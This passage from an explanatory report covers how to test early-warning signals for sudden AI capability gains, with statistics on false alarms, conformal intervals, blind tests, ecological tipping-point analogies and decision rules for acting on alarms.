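Even a modest gap can use up most of a safety margin. In the earlier example, the alert level was 9.5 hours and the critical level was 16. Suppose a model scores 9.4 hours, which triggers no alert, but would score 1.5 times that, or 14.1 hours, with better elicitation. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach the critical level in about 22 days, but the next test is three months away.

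In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if additional techniques could make it so for less than 1% of the cost of training it. The company later replaced this kind of fixed limit with a requirement to match the effort it expects from adversaries and estimate informally how further research would improve results. The new rule can adapt to new techniques, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the company has met it.

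OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities and reassesses its tests when techniques for drawing out those abilities improve. Google DeepMind also adds supporting software and extra computation to its tests, and draws on monitoring after release.

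Reassessment works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the company can restrict access after someone finds a stronger technique. A company can't withdraw a model's parameters once it has published them, so the margin must cover every technique that people invent for as long as they use the model. OpenAI covers some of these techniques by including fine-tuning in its tests when it plans to release the parameters, but it can only test methods that already exist.

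## How should a warning signal be tested before anyone relies on it?

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the attention-head score that Howe used and METR's trend line are all alarm rules. Researchers can test any of them by the same procedure:

1. Define the event by a fixed criterion.
2. Choose the alarm rule on one set of runs and test it on another.
3. Collect negative runs, including some that look promising but never succeed.
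4. Compare the rule with simple rivals.
5. Report lead time and false alarms together.
6. Give an interval for the date of the event, and check how often such intervals contain it.
7. Freeze the rule and test it blind.
8. Repeat the test after any change in the training method.

Howe proposes a similar procedure as the minimum standard for any early-warning claim.

### Fixing the event and the alarm rule

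A looser definition of grokking cut one of Xu's average lead times from about 4,700 steps to 800, so researchers need to settle the definition before they measure anything.

A single test score is usually too noisy to define an event. Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 45%, and the event is a score of at least 50% on 100 fresh questions. The model will reach that score by luck in 18% of tests, and the chance that it does so at least once in ten tests is 87%. Requiring two such scores in a row lowers that chance to 24%.

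For released models, the definition also has to specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Otherwise an evaluator could record a sudden gain that came from a better harness.

Researchers who test an alarm rule on the same runs they used to choose it will overrate it. Suppose they try 20 unrelated signals on five runs with no sudden capability gain, and each signal has a 50% chance of giving a false alarm on any such run. There is a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 will give no false alarms in all five runs and look perfect.

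Howe chose his thresholds on training runs only, allowed false alarms in at most 5% of negatives, and required at least five negatives on each side of every split. He added the minimum after a fit with a single negative produced a meaningless threshold. Five is still very few, because a rule that gives false alarms in 20% of runs would pass a test on five negatives about a third of the time.

Each training run has to go entirely into either the tuning data or the test data. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so a rule tuned on half of them will do well on the other half even if it fails on every new run. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues resampled whole runs when they calculated the uncertainty of their results.

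### Negative runs that look promising

A training run can be negative, meaning that it ends without the capability, for different reasons. Some runs would gain the capability if training continued, so an alarm in one of them may be right but early. In others, the model has learned a structure that cannot produce the capability. Researchers can also create negative runs on purpose by removing the training data or the part of the network that the capability depends on.

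The most informative negative test cases are failed runs that resemble successful ones until late in training. Xu's six arithmetic runs that never generalised are a good example, because the commutator defect rose in all of them. A one-layer model that cannot copy at all is a much easier test.

Such look-alikes can be hard to build. Howe failed twice before he found a language that provoked false alarms. One of the failed languages was unlearnable, so nothing in training pushed the models to form the attention head he was monitoring. The other contained so much else to learn that the models did not start copying before training ended.

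### How much a clean record proves

If a rule's true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of no alarms in n independent negative runs is (1 − q)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Negative runs, none with an alarm | Upper bound on the true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
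| 299 | 1% |

The figure of 31% given earlier for Howe's ten blocked runs is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

The final version of Howe's rule raised no alarm in any of his 33 manufactured negatives. The 8.7% bound on the false-alarm rate applies to new runs drawn from the same mixture, most of which were easy. Only ten runs came from the language designed to provoke false alarms, and the bound for runs like those is 26%.

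### Simple rivals

A new signal is worth using only if it does better than a simpler method. The simplest is an alarm that goes off at a fixed training step. In Howe's 30 original runs, the models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so an alarm at step 5,000 would have preceded all 30 events by 650 to 2,400 steps without measuring anything. His attention-head alarm gave 825 to 1,125 steps of warning, which is no improvement in lead time alone. But the fixed-step alarm would also have gone off in every negative run, and it could not have distinguished the fast runs from the slow ones.

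A warning signal can also be compared with a threshold on the training loss, the size of the network's parameters, or a formula based on the training settings. For a signal across releases, the natural comparison is the existing trend, extended by a few months. Wang and colleagues also compared their fitted linear rule with the assumption that nothing changes from one step to the next. In runs with moderate weight decay, the rule's relative error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the no-change assumption.

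Two signals can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate, since lowering the threshold can make almost any signal give earlier warning. It also helps to give the rival signal an advantage. Howe let the loss threshold be chosen with hindsight, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain why loss gave such short warning.

### How often an alarm is right

A lead time should account for every run in which the event occurred, including those where the alarm came late or never came. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, the residual raised an alarm in all four grokking runs. Two alarms came before the models generalised, by 142 and 1,062 steps, and two came after. The median lead of about 600 steps leaves out the two late alarms, even though a developer relying on this rule would have had no advance warning in those runs.

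People who receive an alarm need to know how likely the event now is. This depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f, and the base rate b, which is the share of all runs that have the event:

P(event, given an alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The residual gave an early alarm in 4 of 5 grokking runs and a false alarm in 6 of 12 others. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came too late. Leaving that one out, four of the ten alarms were right, or 40%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, but only one run in twenty having the event, an alarm would be right 8% of the time. The table keeps detection at 80% and changes the other two rates:

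| False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right if 5 of 17 runs have the event | If 1 in 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 8% |
| 26% | 56% | 14% |
| 8.7% | 79% | 33% |
| 1% | 97% | 81% |

Researchers set an experiment's base rate when they choose which runs to include, so it may be much higher than in practice. Dangerous capabilities probably appear suddenly in fewer than one run in three. A rule that does well in a balanced experiment could therefore produce mostly false alarms for a developer.

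The rates themselves are also uncertain. With five grokking runs, the 95% interval for the residual's detection rate runs from 28% to 99.5%.

False alarms become even more common when a developer monitors many capabilities. With 50 capabilities, each with an independent alarm that has a 5% false-alarm rate per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run with no sudden gains is 92%.

### An interval for the date

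Split-conformal prediction turns a single predicted date into an interval with a known chance of containing the event. "Split" means that researchers fit the prediction rule to one set of runs and measure its errors on another, the calibration set.

Suppose earlier runs suggest that the event comes 1,000 steps after the alarm. In nine calibration runs, the actual gaps are 890, 940, 970, 985, 1,010, 1,020, 1,050, 1,080 and 1,130 steps, so the prediction is off by 10 to 130 steps. If the next alarm comes at step 6,000, the predicted event is at step 7,000, and the 90% interval is 130 steps either side, from 6,870 to 7,130.

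The 90% figure comes from ranking the errors. If the new run is of the same kind as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The event falls outside the interval only if that error is the largest, which has a one in ten chance of happening. The method does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

In general, for n calibration runs and a coverage of 1 − α, researchers sort the errors and use the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up. An 80% interval in the example uses the eighth smallest error, 110 steps. If k is larger than n, there are too few runs for that coverage. A 90% interval needs at least nine runs, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Howe had 15 runs, so his 90% interval used the largest of their 15 errors.

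The 90% coverage rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. About one in seven calibration sets of nine runs will, by chance, give an interval that covers fewer than 80% of later events. Researchers should therefore check coverage on new runs, but small checks leave a lot of doubt. The true coverage could still be as low as 74% if all ten events in a blind test fall inside their intervals, and as low as 61% if nine do.

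The interval also assumes that the event will happen. After a false alarm, it gives dates for an event that never comes, so a full forecast also needs the probability that the alarm is right. If researchers leave out slow runs that stopped before the event happened, the calibration set will contain mostly short gaps between alarm and event, and the predicted dates will be too early.

### Blind tests and changes of method

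In a blind test, researchers set the pass mark and publish every threshold and constant before the new runs exist, then score the rule once. In one of his blind tests, Howe required at least 7 of 10 events to fall inside their predicted intervals. This mark was fairly lenient, since intervals with only a 50% chance of containing each event would pass 17% of the time, but all ten events fell inside. Blind tests on small models need little computing power, and Howe ran all his experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

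Passing a blind test shows only that a rule still works under the changes tested. Howe's fixed-delay rule passed two blind tests in which the models learned about as fast as before. At half the learning rate, its predicted time for the event would typically have been about 1,100 steps or more too early.

A conformal interval's guarantee also holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. Developers should therefore repeat the test after changing the learning rate, data, architecture or post-training. They should also retest trends across model releases after such changes, as the arrival of reasoning models showed.

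### Tipping points in lakes and climates

Ecologists and climate scientists have tested warning signals on lakes, animal populations and past climates, which they can rarely observe more than once. Much of their work concerns tipping points, where a small further change in conditions abruptly moves a system into a different state. For example, a clear lake can suddenly turn murky after nutrients have risen slowly for years.

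A stable lake recovers after a disturbance such as a storm. As it approaches a tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, describe a stable system with this equation:

dX = r·(θ − X)·dt + σ·dB

X is the state of the system, such as the number of fish, and θ is its resting value. The recovery rate r determines how strongly the system returns to θ, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances dB. When r is constant, two results follow:

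- the variance of X is σ²/(2r);
- the autocorrelation, the correlation between X now and X a time t earlier, is e^(−rt).

Variance and autocorrelation both rise as the recovery rate r falls. If r drops from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation over one unit of time rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance grows because new disturbances arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones, and the autocorrelation rises because the system recovers little between observations.

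The signal can come late. In the standard model of a tipping point, a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear. The recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance to that point, so it is still half its original value when the system has covered three quarters of the distance.

Several kinds of sudden change lack this sign. A large outside shock, such as a sharp increase in fishing, or a run of chance events can push a population over a threshold while its recovery rate is still normal. Conditions can also change too quickly for a trend to show. Even when conditions change slowly, a collapse can come without warning, as *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows with fairly simple ecological models. Whether the usual signals appear in such cases depends on the mathematical structure of the collapse, which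 researchers often learn only afterwards. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies the opposite problem, classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip.

Early results were encouraging. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) looked for slowing down before abrupt shifts in the Earth's past climate. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years, with a neighbouring lake for comparison. It reports warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals can work in a real ecosystem. But with only one comparison lake, even a result with no false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of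 up to 95%.

### The selection bias in past transitions

Researchers who study the past usually pick cases because a sudden change occurred. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested how this selection affects the evidence. They simulated 1,000 animal populations in constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. When they looked only at those 266, many showed rising variance and autocorrelation just before collapsing.

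A population rarely drifts far from its stable size, because it is always being pulled back. To collapse by chance, it needs a quick series of losses. Those losses make successive observations more alike and increase the variance, just as critical slowing down would. Someone studying only the collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that they had lost stability and that the signal had detected it.

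The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake made in court. A prosecutor may show that an innocent person is very unlikely to match a witness's description, but that does not make a person who matches it likely to be guilty, because several innocent people in a city of millions may match. Similarly, a signal that often appears before populations collapse may also appear in many populations that survive.

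The remedy is to run the same system many times and count every result. Ecologists can rarely do this outside the laboratory, but AI researchers can retrain small models as often as their budgets allow. A study of only famous jumps in capability would repeat the ecologists' mistake.

### What later tests found

In their other paper, Boettiger and Hastings estimated error rates for three datasets: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and a past glaciation recorded in Antarctic ice. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then generated 500 artificial series from each model. They compared rising variance with a likelihood method, which measures how much better the second model fits than the first.

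| Dataset | Collapses that variance detects at 5% false alarms | Collapses that the likelihood method detects at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 100% |

On the two real datasets, rising variance was no better than an alarm that goes off at random in 5% of cases. The likelihood method's result is a best case, because the artificial series came from the same two models that the method compares. The ranking also depends on the threshold. At 90% detection on the simulated population, variance had a slightly lower false alarm rate than the likelihood method, 49% against 55%.

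In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on plankton records from nine real lakes, with 44 series that led to a tipping point and 242 that did not. Most signals did no better than chance. The best group of methods classified 71% of yearly cases correctly, but the interval of 47% to 87% includes the 50% expected from guessing. The test was also generous, because the researchers had prepared the data in the way that gave the best results for lakes with a transition.

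EWSNet, a machine-learning model in the same test, shows why a detection rate alone is misleading. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the stable series. At the base rate in this collection, about 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for an alarm that always goes off. The other version correctly identified 77% of the stable series but detected only 12% of the transitions.

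O'Brien and colleagues found tipping points in only four lakes, so the 44 series are not 44 independent events. Many of the other abrupt changes were of a different kind, for which critical slowing down gives no reason to expect a warning. A sudden gain in a training run also need not involve a slow loss of stability. Researchers would have to show that it does for a particular capability before using variance or autocorrelation to predict the gain.

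The choice of analysis settings can also affect a warning signal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends repeating each analysis with different window lengths and reporting the failures along with the successes. In Wang and colleagues' grokking runs, lengthening the window from 250 to 500 steps moved the average peak of the residual by about 300 steps.

### One large run and no negatives

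A frontier developer may train only one model of a given size and so have no comparable run in which the capability never appeared. It then cannot measure the warning signal's false-alarm rate at that scale, but it can gather weaker evidence in three ways.

A developer can backtest a warning signal on saved checkpoints from earlier large runs, going through them in order and using only the data that existed at each one. This rules out smoothing a curve with later points or setting a threshold from the final score. The backtest should include every earlier run with usable checkpoints, whether or not it had a sudden gain.

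The same method can be used for model releases, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* does in its half-year tests. Its tests go back to early 2024 for mathematics and science, but only to late 2025 for coding and cybersecurity, because too few earlier models had been tested in those fields. The history is therefore shortest in two of the fields where a sudden gain could be most dangerous. Three of the four prediction methods also became less accurate as new models moved further ahead of earlier ones. Developers should check for this pattern, because they most need the forecast when the jump is large.

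Backtests are never fully blind, because the people who design the rule usually know when the past jumps happened.

The developer can also train smaller models with the capability blocked. Howe considers a library of such runs the most useful part of his work for frontier developers. If each small run costs 0.1% as much as the large one, 59 of them would cost about 6% as much. If none triggered a false alarm, that would put the false-alarm rate for small runs below 5%. Part of that budget should go on look-alikes.

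A threshold that works for one model may not work for a larger one. With moderate weight decay, the residual that Wang and colleagues measured peaked at an average of 0.24 in their smallest network, 0.63 in the middle one and 0.84 in the largest. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have missed most peaks in the smallest network. Blocked runs at several sizes would show whether the appropriate threshold changes with model size. A developer could then extrapolate the change or set the threshold relative to each run's own baseline.

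The developer can record a forecast before each training run or release, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's programming scores. The forecast should state a probability that the model will meet a fixed criterion. A developer that wants to keep the forecast secret at first can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, and reveal the text later. Anyone can then check that the forecast has not changed.

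For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one release in five meets the criterion. A forecaster who always gives 20% scores 0.16, while one who gives 70% before the releases that meet it and 10% before the others scores 0.026.

With four releases a year, testing a signal on one capability yields ten cases in two and a half years. Forecasting 20 capabilities at each release gives more data, but one unexpected training method can make all 20 forecasts wrong, so they count for much less than 20 independent tests.

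### When to act on an alarm

No false-alarm rate is acceptable in every case, because the right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Boettiger and Hastings object that ordinary significance tests treat a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) likewise supports basing the choice on decision theory. The rule is to act when

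p · L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that acting would avert if the event happens, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose one run in twenty gains a dangerous capability, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those runs and in 50% of the others. Extra testing costs $1 million and would avert a loss of $30 million if the capability is there, so the developer should test whenever the probability that a run has the capability is above 3.3%. An alarm raises that probability from 5% to 8%, and the absence of one lowers it to 2%, so the developer should test after an alarm and not otherwise.

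| Policy | Average cost per run, including losses |
|---|---|
| Never test | $1.50 million |
| Always test | $1.00 million |
| Test after an alarm | $0.82 million |

Although more than nine in ten of its warnings are false, even this poor alarm saves money, but only when the loss averted is between about $13 million and $48 million. For smaller losses, testing isn't worth the cost even after an alarm, and for larger ones, the developer should test every run whether or not there is an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, the range would widen to between $3 million and $88 million.

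Lead time affects L in the rule. If safeguards take three weeks to build and the alarm comes one week before the capability appears, acting may avert only a small part of the loss. A developer can also set different thresholds for different actions. An 8% probability may justify a few days of extra testing, while stopping an expensive training run would require a higher probability or a larger loss.

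The response to a warning should be tested too, because it can do harm. Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate when the residual triggered an alarm, to see whether this would speed up grokking. It did not do so reliably, and in one run out of ten it prevented grokking. Halving the rate at a fixed or random time did not prevent grokking in any run.
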